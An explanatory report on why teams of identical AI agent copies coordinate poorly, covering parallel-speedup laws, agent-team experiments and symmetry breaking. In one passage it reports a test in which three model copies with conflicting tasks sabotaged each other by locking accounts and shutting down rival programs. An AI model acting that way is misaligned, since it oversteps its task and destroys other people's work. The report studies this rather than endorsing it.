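# Coordination limits in teams of identical, fast AI copies

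## What identical AI copies are and what they share

A company that has trained an AI model can run thousands of copies of it at once. The copies start with the same abilities, work faster than people and exchange text in seconds. Developers already use them in teams, mostly for software and research, and the largest teams so far have had about ten thousand members. How much a team gets done depends partly on how good each copy is and partly on coordination: who does which part, who knows what, and which version of the shared work is current. Computer scientists have studied these problems in groups of processors since the 1960s, and since the 1950s economists have studied teams whose members all want the same thing. AI copies fit the assumptions of both lines of research better than human staff do.

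### How one model runs as many copies

A model is a trained neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. The model reads and writes text in units called tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. To produce each token, it processes its context, which is all the text in view at that moment, including its instructions, any messages it has received and its earlier work. It calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one and adds it to the end of the text. The next token depends only on the weights, the context and chance.

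A copy is one running instance of the model. Many copies usually share a single set of weights in the chips' memory, and the chips process the copies' contexts in parallel. Each copy needs its own memory only for its context and the intermediate results computed from it. Two copies are identical when they have the same weights, instructions and context. Even then they may write different words, because the model usually picks each token partly at random.

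An agent is a copy that works towards a goal in steps, using tools such as a code editor or a search engine. Many teams have a lead, an agent that divides the task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. One reason to divide the work is to keep material from one subtask out of the context used for another. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of five independent subtasks. If one copy does them in sequence, its context during the fifth still holds everything from the first four, which takes up memory and can confuse the model. Five copies can each start with a clean context, and they finish sooner.

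Teams differ in how much one member's work can affect another's. In Grok 4 Heavy, according to Epoch AI, several copies attempt the same problem. Anthropic's Claude Research gives each agent a separate part of a question, and no agent changes anything that another is using. Anthropic's Claude Code lets several agents edit the same set of program files, so one agent's edit can break another's work.

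### What copies have in common and what each has alone

Copies with identical weights have the same skills and general knowledge. They also share habits of interpretation, so two copies will tend to read an ambiguous instruction the same way. The copies in a team can all start from identical written instructions too, which takes almost no effort to arrange.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) lists only three things that can make one agent differ from another: its model, its context and its scaffolding (the software that gives it tools and passes its messages). When all three match, agents can behave very similarly. In one trial, 30 agents with the same model came online together to build a computer game, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". This similarity helps when an agent has to guess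 what another agent called something, but it causes problems when each agent needs a different name.

Copies differ only in what each has read and done since it started. Suppose one agent has spent an hour tracing a fault in a program. Its context holds the error logs, the explanations it has ruled out and the one it now favours. A second agent with the same weights has none of this and cannot work it out from the weights alone. The first agent has to write it down, or somebody has to start a new copy from the first one's context, which programmers call forking. A forked copy begins with everything in the original's context at that moment, which no human organisation can arrange for a new colleague.

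Forking does not pool what a whole team has learned, because a context has a maximum size. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest model for general use in late 2026, has a limit of one million tokens, or about 1,500 A4 pages, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. A thousand copies could therefore hold 1.5 million different pages in their combined contexts, but each copy could hold only a thousandth of that at a time. It would have to receive the rest as summaries.

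Adding an AI copy to a team avoids nearly all the difficulties of hiring an engineer. A firm has to find the engineer, judge their ability from interviews, and wait some months while they learn how things work. It also has to pay and supervise someone with their own interests, who may prefer easy tasks, hide mistakes or leave for a competitor. With copies, a test of one is informative about all the others, and every new copy has the same skills as the first as soon as it starts. Copies draw no salary and don't compete for promotion. They do need computing time, and they still need the local knowledge that a new employee picks up over those months, which usually comes from a file that each copy reads when it starts.

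People hold planning meetings because an hour of talk may save weeks of misdirected work. Among agents, as Anthropic points out, passing on context takes about as much computation as acting on it, since both consist of reading and writing tokens. A long briefing may take as much computation as doing the job. A message between copies takes very few resources by human standards, but not especially few compared with the work itself. A team that works like a human office may therefore use much of its computation on talk.

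### Why people expect much of such teams

The best-known statement of the hope is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He imagined a model more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The computers that had trained it could run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In a 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeated the definition and asked readers to picture 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, able to take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours.

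Amodei did not expect this country to transform everything overnight. The 2024 essay lists what might hold it back: the speed of the outside world, missing data, problems too chaotic to predict, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics. The list is sensible, but everything on it lies outside the team. In defining the country, Amodei writes only that the copies could work together "in the same way humans would collaborate", perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular tasks. This is a large assumption, because collaboration among even a few thousand people is slow and expensive, and nobody has experience of it among 50 million people on one project.

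A common argument in online forums is that copies should collaborate better than humans because their weights are identical. Any copy can understand what another has written, and any improvement from further training can be distributed to all of them at once. Training a model also takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the machines that trained it can then run a great many copies. One version of the argument assumes a cluster of 24,000 chips, each able to produce 2,000 tokens per second from a mid-sized model. At 40 tokens per second per copy, the cluster could run 1.2 million copies on the day training ends.

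Critics in the same discussions object that the sum leaves out memory. If the copies have long contexts, the chips run out of memory well before they run out of computing power, so the number of copies could be much lower. Critics also note that human groups benefit from members who think differently, while a million identical copies might all have the same blind spot. One programmer remarked that programmers can be baffled in the morning by code they wrote the night before.

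That last remark shows the weak point in the forum argument. The programmer had the same skills as before but had lost the context in which the code made sense, and identical weights do not restore that context. The argument is right that copies share skills and habits of reading, which saves a good deal of explanation, but this does not guarantee that a copy will understand a message whose background it has never seen.

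### How fast copies write

The claims about speed are easier to check. In 2024 Amodei estimated that AI systems read a page in a couple of seconds and wrote one in about 20 seconds. At 500 words per page, that is about 33 tokens per second for writing. Models have become faster since. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 103 tokens per second in November 2026, and it lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Max), released in September, at 71.

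Customers can also pay for more speed. Anthropic's fast mode writes up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the price per token, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) announced that a model with a trillion weights could write more than 1,000 tokens per second, about ten times its normal speed, for three times the price. Xiaomi offered this for only two weeks, and only to approved applicants, because it had too little of the necessary hardware.

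| Writer | Tokens per second | Time for a 500-word page |
|---|---|---|
| Person typing 40 words a minute | 0.9 | 12.5 minutes |
| Person speaking 150 words a minute | 3.3 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 71 | 9 seconds |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 103 | 6.5 seconds |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | up to about 260 | 2.6 seconds |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed | 1,000 | 0.7 seconds |

On these figures, Claude Fable 5.2 writes about 115 times as fast as the typist and 30 times as fast as the speaker. An hour of uninterrupted writing costs about $15 at the standard price of $40 per million tokens written, not counting the cost of the tokens the copy reads.

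A model of this kind works more slowly than its writing speed suggests, though. It writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Artificial Analysis measured a wait of 232 seconds before the first token of Claude Fable 5.2's answer. At 103 tokens per second, that is enough time to write about 24,000 tokens, or 36 pages. The model averaged 44 minutes per task in the firm's test set, compared with a median of 13 minutes for comparable models, although it had the highest score of all. It also read about a hundred tokens for every one it wrote, counting the same context again each time an agent takes a step. A working copy is mostly reading and reasoning, and a colleague who needs its result has to wait until it finishes.

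### The ideal case, and the limits that remain

Theorists start from an idealised team whose members have equal ability, share a single goal, and can communicate quickly, accurately and with little effort. Economists say such a group faces a team problem when its members want the same outcome but each knows different things. Teams of AI copies can come very close to this ideal, which no human organisation does, though they fit some of its assumptions better than others.

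Identical copies are almost guaranteed to have equal ability, at least until further training or long separate histories make them differ. Messages between them arrive quickly and unaltered, and the reader shares the writer's habits of interpretation, though not always its context. But the copies may not share a single goal, because each takes its task from its instructions, which can conflict even when the weights are identical. Anthropic tested this by having three copies of one model rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language and initially unaware of the others. With every model tested, the copies soon mistook each other's work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it, locking accounts and writing scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force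 or did not end at all. The ideal case therefore requires compatible instructions as well as identical weights.

Where the ideal case holds, it removes the work of hiring and training and much of the problem of incentives, which together make up a large part of managers' work. Other difficulties remain. When a thousand copies write one large program, some parts cannot begin until others are finished, and most of the team has nothing useful to do while it waits. When several tasks are open at once, copies that reason alike may all pick the same one. They all change the same files, and two of them may disagree about which version is current. The fact that settles a design question may be in the context of one agent that doesn't know anyone needs it. If the model tends to misread a certain kind of specification, all thousand copies may misread it the same way, and having another copy check the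 work will probably not catch the error. Writing code faster also does not shorten a test that takes an hour to run.

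## How much faster a team can finish: serial work, queues and messages

A thousand copies would finish a task in a thousandth of the time one copy would take if they could share the work evenly and never had to wait for one another. This rarely happens, and engineers who build computers with many processors have formulas for how much the waiting slows the work. The formulas give similar results for five copies but very different ones for a thousand.

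### Work that the team cannot split

Suppose a task takes one copy 100 hours. During 5 of those hours no other work can go on, perhaps because one copy has to settle the design of a program before the others can write its parts. Any number of copies can share the remaining 95 hours. Ten copies then finish in 14.5 hours, and a hundred copies finish in 5 hours 57 minutes. No team, however large, can finish in less than 5 hours, which is a twentieth of the time one copy needs.

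To put this in general terms, let p be the share of the work that the team can split, and count one copy's time for the whole task as 1. The serial fraction, 1 − p, takes as long as before. N copies finish the rest in p/N. The speedup is one copy's time divided by the team's time:

S(N) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

This is Amdahl's law. As N grows, p/N shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1 / (1 − p). With p = 0.95, that limit is 1 / 0.05 = 20. Most of the gain comes from the first hundred copies. Twenty copies give a speedup of 10.3, a hundred give 16.8 and a thousand give 19.6.

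The law is named after the IBM computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued for it in words, without the formula, in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967). He estimated that managing data, which he called housekeeping, had accounted for about 40% of executed instructions over the previous ten years. He thought designers might halve that share but probably couldn't cut it by two-thirds. Since the housekeeping seemed to be sequential, it alone would limit a parallel computer to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one. He concluded that work on parallel speed was wasted unless sequential speed rose by nearly as much.

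The same advice applies to AI copies. In the example above, a hundred copies spend 5 of their 5.95 hours on the serial part. Doubling the team would save less than half an hour. Running the serial part 2.5 times as fast, the most that Anthropic's fast mode offers, would save three hours.

### Larger tasks for larger teams

Amdahl's law applies to a task of fixed size. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) objected that people seldom use a bigger computer to run a task of the same size. His group at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States had run three physics programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial parts took 0.4 to 0.8% of the time on one processor, so by Amdahl's formula the machine should have been only about 110 to 200 times as fast as a single processor. The group reported speedups of 1,016, 1,020 and 1,021. According to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing*,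 a NASA report from May 1988, newspapers and even the magazine *Science* suggested that the result had disproved a basic law of computing.

It had not, because Gustafson's group had enlarged the problems along with the machine. Someone who gets a more powerful computer typically simulates a finer grid or more time steps, and lets the program run for about as long as before. The serial parts, such as loading the program, hardly grow. Let s be the serial share of the time that the parallel machine takes. One processor would need s + (1 − s)N times as long for the same enlarged problem, so the speedup is

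S(N) = N − (N − 1)s

With s = 0.05, a thousand processors are 950 times as fast as one.

The formulas agree once both use the same serial share. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that Gustafson measured this share against the running time on many processors, while Amdahl measured it against the time on one. A serial part that takes 5% of the time on a thousand processors would take only about 0.005% of the time on one. With that figure, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 950.

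Which formula applies to a team of copies depends on what the customer wants. A firm that needs one faulty program repaired by tonight has a fixed task, so Amdahl's limit applies. If the firm wants thousands of programs checked, extra copies can check more of them in the same time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) draws this distinction for people who work with AI agents. In its model, the serial part is the thinking a person must do about whatever is new in a task. More agents do not shorten that thinking, but they let the person get through more routine problems. The claim that a million copies will do a million times as much work may therefore be plausible for a large collection of separate problems but quite wrong for any one of them.

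### The longest chain of steps

A single number p describes a real project only crudely, because each step has its own prerequisites. Computer scientists draw the steps as a graph, with an arrow from each step to those that need its result. The total work, T₁, is the time one worker would need to do every step. The longest chain of dependent steps takes time T∞, which even an unlimited team would need. N workers therefore need at least T₁/N and at least T∞ to finish. The greatest possible speedup is T₁/T∞, which lecture slides from the University of Washington (2022) call the parallelism of the task.

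Brent's theorem also gives an upper limit on the finishing time. If no worker sits idle while a step is ready, the team needs at most T₁/N + T∞, as *Parallel Work Inflation, Memory Effects, and their Empirical Analysis* (2017) sets out. Suppose a job has 100 hours of work, its longest chain of dependent steps takes 10 hours, and handing out the steps takes no time. Ten copies will finish in 10 to 20 hours. A hundred copies will finish in 10 to 11 hours, so a thousand would save at most one more hour.

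Amdahl's formula can underestimate the speedup because it assumes that everyone else waits during serial work, when chains of serial steps can often run alongside other work. Suppose a task has twenty steps of equal length, ten that form a chain and ten that are independent. One copy can work through the chain while a second does the other ten steps, which gives a speedup of 2. For two copies and p = 0.5, Amdahl's formula gives only 1.33.

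Within the range that Brent's theorem allows, adding processors can lengthen the time needed for a fixed set of tasks. Graham (1966) studied such cases in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*. In one example, a list has nine jobs that take, in order, 3, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9 hours. The 4-hour jobs cannot start until the last 2-hour job on the list is done, and the 9-hour job cannot start until the 3-hour job is done. Each free worker takes the first job on the list that is ready. With three workers, one can start the 9-hour job after 3 hours, and the team finishes after 12. With four workers, the 4-hour jobs start sooner and keep everyone busy until hour 6. Only then does a worker start the 9-hour job, so the team finishes after 15 hours. Agents that take tasks in order from a shared list can also finish later when the team has more agents.

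Researchers who build agent teams now measure the longest chain directly, usually calling it the critical path. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that work off this path does not affect the finishing time but still costs money. In research teams where a lead sends out subagents, the longest branch determines the finishing time, and according to *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), launching more subagents does not shorten that branch. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as leads, supports this. Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate of parallel work, yet it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a slightly lower rate. The time saved depended on whether the lead avoided needless waiting and repeated work.

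### Queues and messages

All of these bounds leave out the cost of coordination. Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, added it in 1993 with a formula that he named the Universal Scalability Law. In the notation of *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008), the output of N processors relative to one is

C(N) = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

The number α measures queueing for shared resources, and β measures the delay from keeping every pair of processors informed about each other's changes. If both are zero, output grows in proportion to N.

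Suppose each agent works alone for 19 minutes and then needs one minute with something that only one agent can use at a time, such as a program that merges changes into the shared code. Each agent needs this resource for one minute in twenty, so α = 0.05. The resource can serve at most twenty agents in twenty minutes, so the team can never do more than twenty times the work of one agent. With β = 0, the formula is identical to Amdahl's law, with α as the serial fraction. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, proved that it then describes the worst case, in which all the agents ask for the resource at once and then queue. Agents that ask at different times do better than the formula predicts, though the limit of twenty remains.

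The software company Cursor ran into such a queue. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how Cursor's coding agents claimed tasks in a shared file, which an agent had to lock before changing. Some agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Even when the lock worked, most agents spent most of their time waiting, and twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. If queueing was the only cause of the slowdown, α was between 0.3 and 0.47, and no number of agents could have done more than about three and a half times the work of one. Cursor later gave up this arrangement and ran hundreds of agents on one project.

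The β term grows faster because it is proportional to the number of pairs of copies. N copies form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so five copies form 10 pairs and a thousand form 499,500. Gunther compares the term's effect to Brooks's law, the remark by the software engineer Frederick Brooks that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Part of the delay Brooks described came from training the newcomers. Copies largely avoid that, but each new copy still adds a possible exchange with every other copy.

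If α = 0.05 and β = 0.0001, and a task would take one copy 100 hours, the time a team of N copies needs has three parts: an equal share of the work, 100/N hours; queueing, 100α(N − 1)/N hours; and keeping up with the others, 100β(N − 1) hours. For 97 copies these are about 1.0, 4.9 and 1.0 hours, a total of 6.9, so the team produces about 14 times as much per hour as one copy. A thousand copies each have only six minutes of work, but they spend 5 hours queueing and 10 hours keeping up. They finish in 15.1 hours, so they produce only about 6.6 times as much per hour as one copy. Output peaks at N = √((1 − α)/β), or about 97 copies, because beyond that each new copy adds more time for messages than it saves on the work.

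| Copies | Amdahl, 5% serial | Gustafson, 5% serial | Gunther, α = 0.05, β = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 19.1 | 10.1 |
| 97 | 16.7 | 92.2 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 950 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 9,500 | 0.95 |

With these values, a thousand copies produce slightly less than ten would, and ten thousand produce less than a single copy would. The values are only an illustration, and the peak depends heavily on β. Dividing β by 100 moves the peak to about 975 copies, and multiplying β by 100 moves it to about 10.

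β depends on how the team is organised. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) note in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* that N(N − 1)/2 counts the possible channels, not the messages that agents send. Copies that check separate programs don't need to exchange messages. If every message goes through a lead, a team of a thousand needs only 999 channels, but the lead has to read every message, and the other copies may have to queue for its attention.

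### Twenty small coding tasks and one to five copies

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of these ideas on AI teams in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*. They formed teams of one to five agents, all running the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). Each team had to write twenty short Python functions, each in its own file with its own tests, for a mathematics library, a program to analyse sales data or one to draw graphics. The researchers ran every combination five times.

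They varied how much of the work the agents could do in parallel. In the highly parallel version, two of the twenty functions formed a chain and the rest were independent. The chain had ten functions in the mixed version and sixteen in the highly serial one. The agents worked in rounds. In each round, they all saw an updated task list and then replied at the same time with messages, code or both.

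In the first experiment, a program assigned the functions before work began and gave each chain to a single agent. Speedups followed the predicted order, with the highest on the parallel tasks, lower ones on the mixed tasks and almost none on the serial tasks. Even on the parallel tasks, teams typically reached a speedup of only 2.19, significantly below what Amdahl's law predicts. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall, and the Claude teams, taken alone, were not significantly below the prediction.

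Mieczkowski and colleagues treat Amdahl's law as an upper bound on speedup, but for these tasks the longest chain sets a stricter limit. If all the functions take equally long, the two limits compare as follows for a team of five.

| Functions in the chain | Amdahl's law | Limit from chain and team size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 10 of 20 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 16 of 20 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

A well-run team could therefore have beaten the Amdahl line, and the losses were larger than the comparison with it suggests.

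In the second experiment the agents chose their own tasks, and the median speedup was 0.88, compared with 1.36 for the teams with preassigned tasks. At 0.88, a team takes about 14% longer than one agent working alone. Amdahl's law cannot account for this slowdown because its formula never gives a speedup below 1, so the extra time must have gone into coordination.

Some of it went into repairing damage. Agents edited the same file in the same round and overwrote each other's work, although the software was supposed to let only one agent at a time lock a file. They also replaced files that a teammate had finished in an earlier round, and tried to write functions that depended on others not yet written. In one run, three Gemini agents claimed the first task in the first round, and one planned to round numbers to three decimal places while another planned to round to two. The median number of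 failed tests during the work was 19 when agents chose their own tasks and 4 when they did not.

Messages also took up time. Self-organised teams sent many more, and the number rose with team size (correlation 0.48). These teams also had more idle rounds, in which an agent used tokens and sent messages but completed nothing. In one Gemini run on a mixed task, 45% of the replies achieved nothing, and an agent with no work left said "I'll stand by and cheer them on". A Claude agent reported for thirteen rounds in a row that it was still blocked.

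Choosing tasks freely did seem to help with stragglers, the agents that take unusually long and hold up everyone who needs their results. Stragglers are a bigger problem for larger teams, which are more likely to have at least one. If each agent has a 5% chance of stalling, the chance that at least one will stall is 23% in a team of five and almost 100% in a team of a hundred. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured how far the slowest agent in each round lagged behind the average. The median gap was 2.64 seconds with preassigned tasks and 1.42 seconds when agents chose their own. With preassigned tasks, it was also longer on mixed tasks (3.91 seconds) than on parallel ones (1.73 seconds).

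The researchers' explanation is that a fast agent could pick up work that a slow one would otherwise have kept. This is plausible, but a self-organised team also sent more replies that contained only a short message, and an agent is less likely to fall far behind on a short reply. Large computing systems deal with delays more reliably by giving a late task to a second machine and using whichever result arrives first. A team of copies can do the same by starting another copy, though some work is then done twice.

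Teams often used extra tokens out of proportion to the time they saved. On serial tasks with preassigned work, teams used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent for a speedup of 1.13. On the other preassigned tasks, token use rose more nearly in proportion to speedup. In self-organised teams, token use increased with team size but speedup did not. A later section compares teams with a single copy that has the same budget.

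### What five copies cannot show

Some details of the study make the self-organised teams look better than they were. Agents reported when they had finished a function, and the software did not check that the function passed its tests. The researchers also repeated runs that failed to finish in time, and left them out if they kept failing. All 91 of these repeats were for self-organised teams, 60 of them with GPT-5.2.

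Results on these tasks could understate or overstate how much teamwork helps. One exchange of messages may take longer than writing a function of a few lines, so teamwork might help more with longer subtasks. On the other hand, the agents had exact specifications and a complete list of which function depended on which. In a real project they would have to discover the dependencies as they worked.

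The study also did not test Gunther's law, which Mieczkowski and colleagues leave for future work, along with Gustafson's. Five copies would hardly have been enough to test it. With the values used earlier, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 4.17 for five copies and Gunther's gives 4.16, a difference far too small to measure. For a thousand copies, the two differ by a factor of three. A slowdown at five copies shows that coordination can take more time than it saves, but it doesn't show at what size a team with better rules for sharing work would be fastest.

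### Choosing what to split, and larger teams

Better rules can help a great deal. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, start from the observation that parallel teams are often slower than a single agent, and they name two causes. Each worker has to rediscover things that the lead already knows, and somebody has to reconcile the results afterwards. Splitting a group of independent subtasks therefore saves time only if

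sum of all their times > longest single time + rediscovery + reconciliation

Their system estimates both sides before it starts. It uses expected output tokens in place of time because models predict their token use much better than their working time. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.77 for tokens and 0.16 for time. The system splits the work only where the expected ratio is above 1.9. To reduce the two kinds of overhead, it forks each worker from the lead's context and writes down shared conventions, such as names and formats, before the workers begin.

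On nine programming and writing tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system built by Lin, Ye and colleagues finished 2.6 times as fast on average as Claude Code with no added instructions for teamwork. Quality was about the same (98.2% against 97.1% of the points on a checklist that another model scored). Two older systems that run workers in parallel produced fewer words per second than plain Claude Code did. An important part of the gain came from recognizing which work not to split. When the researchers made their system split everything it could, output per second fell by 32% on the four tasks they tested. In a mathematics reference book, for instance, the chapters went faster in parallel, but the appendices, which were full of cross-references, went faster one after another.

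Experiments with more than five agents have had mixed results. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled teams from 10 to 20 agents without giving them more rounds. Most models completed more tasks in total, but their efficiency fell, from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini. In Gunther's terms, most of these teams had not yet reached the peak but gained less and less from new members. Wu and colleagues had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, which they call the optimum. But total token use kept rising with team size, and the comparison did not measure time, so it doesn't show which team size is fastest.

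*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) reports that the share of effort spent on coordination stayed at 18% as teams grew from 64 to 256 agents, with no significant change in the quality of the work. But the average time rose from 10.9 to 13.0 minutes, and about 45% of the agents in the team of 256 chose to sit out. The result is therefore only weak evidence against a growing message overhead, since 256 busy agents might have needed more coordination. To estimate α and β for AI copies, researchers would have to time the same large task at many team sizes, with enough work to keep every copy busy.

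## Why identical copies choose the same task, and how they can divide up

When the agents in Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiment chose their own work, three copies of Gemini read the same list, reasoned about it in the same way, and claimed the first task in the same round. In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin proved that identical machines cannot be sure of avoiding such clashes, however good their program is. Her proof assumes that the machines have no names and never act at random. A team can divide its work if its members have distinct names or can make random choices.

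### Why identical processors cannot elect a leader

Angluin studied networks of processors that have to elect a leader, meaning that exactly one processor must end in a "leader" state and all the others in a "non-leader" state. In the standard example, the processors form a ring and each exchanges messages only with its neighbours. All the processors run the same program, and none has a name or number. The program is also deterministic, meaning that the same state and messages always lead to the same next state.

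The lecture notes *Leader Election* prove the result round by round. Every processor in the ring starts in the same state, so in the first round they all send and receive the same message, make the same calculation, and end in the same new state. Every later round also starts with identical states, so it ends with identical states too. Therefore, either all the processors declare themselves leader in the same round, or none ever does.

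Telling the processors how many of them there are, or letting each one message all the others, doesn't help. Dividing up tasks is at least as hard as electing a leader, because if two copies could always split two tasks between them, whichever took the first task could serve as leader. So a team that meets Angluin's assumptions cannot divide its work by reasoning alone, since any reasoning that makes one copy choose a task makes every other copy choose the same task.

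AI copies seldom meet these assumptions exactly, but they come close when they start at the same moment with the same instructions. In *LoopBench*, Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues (2025) placed three, five or eleven agents in a ring. Each agent repeatedly chose one of two colours and tried to differ from its neighbours. When all the agents have the same colour, they all switch and clash again. Most of the models tested never got out of this loop. Agents running OpenAI's o3 did, after some of them decided to wait a turn before switching. In a smaller trial, an agent running GPT-5.1 proposed that the agent with the lowest number should switch while the others kept their colours. A simple program in which each agent had a 30% chance of reconsidering its colour each turn came closer to the best possible colouring than o3 did.

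### Names and random choice

Processors connected in a ring can easily elect a leader if each has its own number. Each processor sends its number around the ring and passes on only numbers higher than any it has seen. The processor that gets its own number back is the leader. In a team of AI copies, the program that starts them can write a different number or role into each copy's instructions. A thousand copies with a list of a thousand tasks can then each take the task with their number, without exchanging any messages.

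Processors without names can use random choice instead. In Itai and Rodeh's *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, each of n processors volunteers with probability 1/n. If exactly one volunteers, it becomes the leader. If several do, only they take part in the next phase, and if nobody does, the same processors try again. With a thousand processors, the chance of exactly one volunteer is about 37%. For large rings, the procedure takes 2.44 phases on average, whatever the ring's size, but no fixed number of phases is certain to be enough. The processors also need to know n. Otherwise, if opposite processors in a ring of six happen to draw the same random numbers, none of them can tell it from a ring of three.

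AI copies have a built-in source of chance because they pick each token partly at random. Developers control the amount of randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings it picks others more often.

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested both ways to avoid choosing the same task on pairs of agents running the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Each pair had ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls. The two agents chose at the same time and could not send messages. If both chose the same target, neither got it. Every agent had instructions for working out a division of labour from the scene and its own role, and the researchers varied only what distinguished the two agents. The table gives the share of 150 runs in which the pair took all eight targets.

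| Difference between the two agents | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| A number (A0 or A1) | 92.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| A label (Leader or Follower) | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

In a second version of the task, the two agents could take a target only if both chose it. They succeeded in every run, with or without a label.

Labels helped only when agents also had a rule for using them. When Yuan and colleagues removed the instructions for working out a division, agents labelled Leader and Follower completed no runs at temperature 0, because they didn't know which balls went with each label. Asking the agents to predict each other helped only partly. When they had to make different choices, their predictions were right about 30% of the time, because an agent predicting its copy mostly repeats its own reasoning.

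Random sampling scored much lower than chance alone would predict. Yuan and colleagues prove that two copies choosing independently, with the same probabilities, among eight targets will collide at least one time in eight. Even with that limit, agents that drew each target with equal probability would have finished within the ten steps in about 98% of runs, compared with the model's 11% at temperature 1.0. The model evidently kept a strong preference for certain targets even at high temperature. A copy that needs a random choice would therefore do better to call a random-number generator than to "pick at random" in its own text.

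### How many tasks a thousand copies cover

Suppose 1,000 copies each pick one of 1,000 equally good tasks at random. One copy misses a given task with probability 999/1,000, so all of them miss it with probability (999/1,000)^1,000, or about 0.368. The team therefore covers about 632 tasks and leaves about 368 untouched.

Coverage is much worse if the copies share a favourite. Let each copy choose one particular task with probability 0.6 and spread the remaining 0.4 evenly over the other 999. The expected number of tasks covered is then

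1 + 999 × (1 − (1 − 0.4/999)^1,000) ≈ 331

About 600 copies do the same task, and the other 400 or so cover 330 tasks between them.

If the copies can see which tasks are done before they choose again, duplicated work slows the team by a limited amount. When each copy is equally likely to choose any remaining task, about 24 tasks remain after the second round and none after the third. When each copy has a 60% chance of choosing the same favourite task in each round, the team needs about five rounds. A team with assigned tasks needs one round, so the first team works at roughly a third of its speed and the second at roughly a fifth.

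The 60% figure comes from Anthropic's game-building trial, in which 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name. In a writers' workshop where agents could write about anything, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic also asked a swarm of agents to work together and each create something impressive. Over half chose to build either a ray tracer (a program that draws pictures by calculating the paths of light rays) or a compiler that could compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another throughout, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

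These are anecdotes, and Anthropic doesn't say how many stories or projects there were in total, but they show that copies can have strong favourites even when their choices are practically unlimited. Agents in ordinary use will usually have more varied contexts, and Anthropic expects them to act less alike than in its trials, though still more alike than people would. Copies can also choose the same task in practical work. A later section describes a team whose agents all set about fixing the same compiler bug.

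### When similarity helps

A shared favourite is an advantage when copies have to match. If two people win a prize only by naming the same number between 1 and 100, they often succeed, because both think of 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called options that stand out focal points. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The measure of success was the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer.

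The models matched one another more often than people did when told simply to pick an answer. When told to coordinate, they did as well as the people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than those in Nottingham, where the best clues were often cultural. Models from the same family matched more often than mixed groups, as one would expect if shared training produces shared favourites. Longer reasoning did not help. One model wrote elaborate justifications and then chose the first option on the list, although the researchers had shuffled the lists.

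In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of thirteen models play one-round games without messages, telling each copy that the other player ran the same model. Most models did well in games that reward making the same choice. In games that reward making different choices, several open-weight models scored below −0.5, on a scale where 0 is the game-theoretic baseline for uncoordinated play and −1 is the worst possible result. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did much better in these games, but the study could not isolate the reasons.

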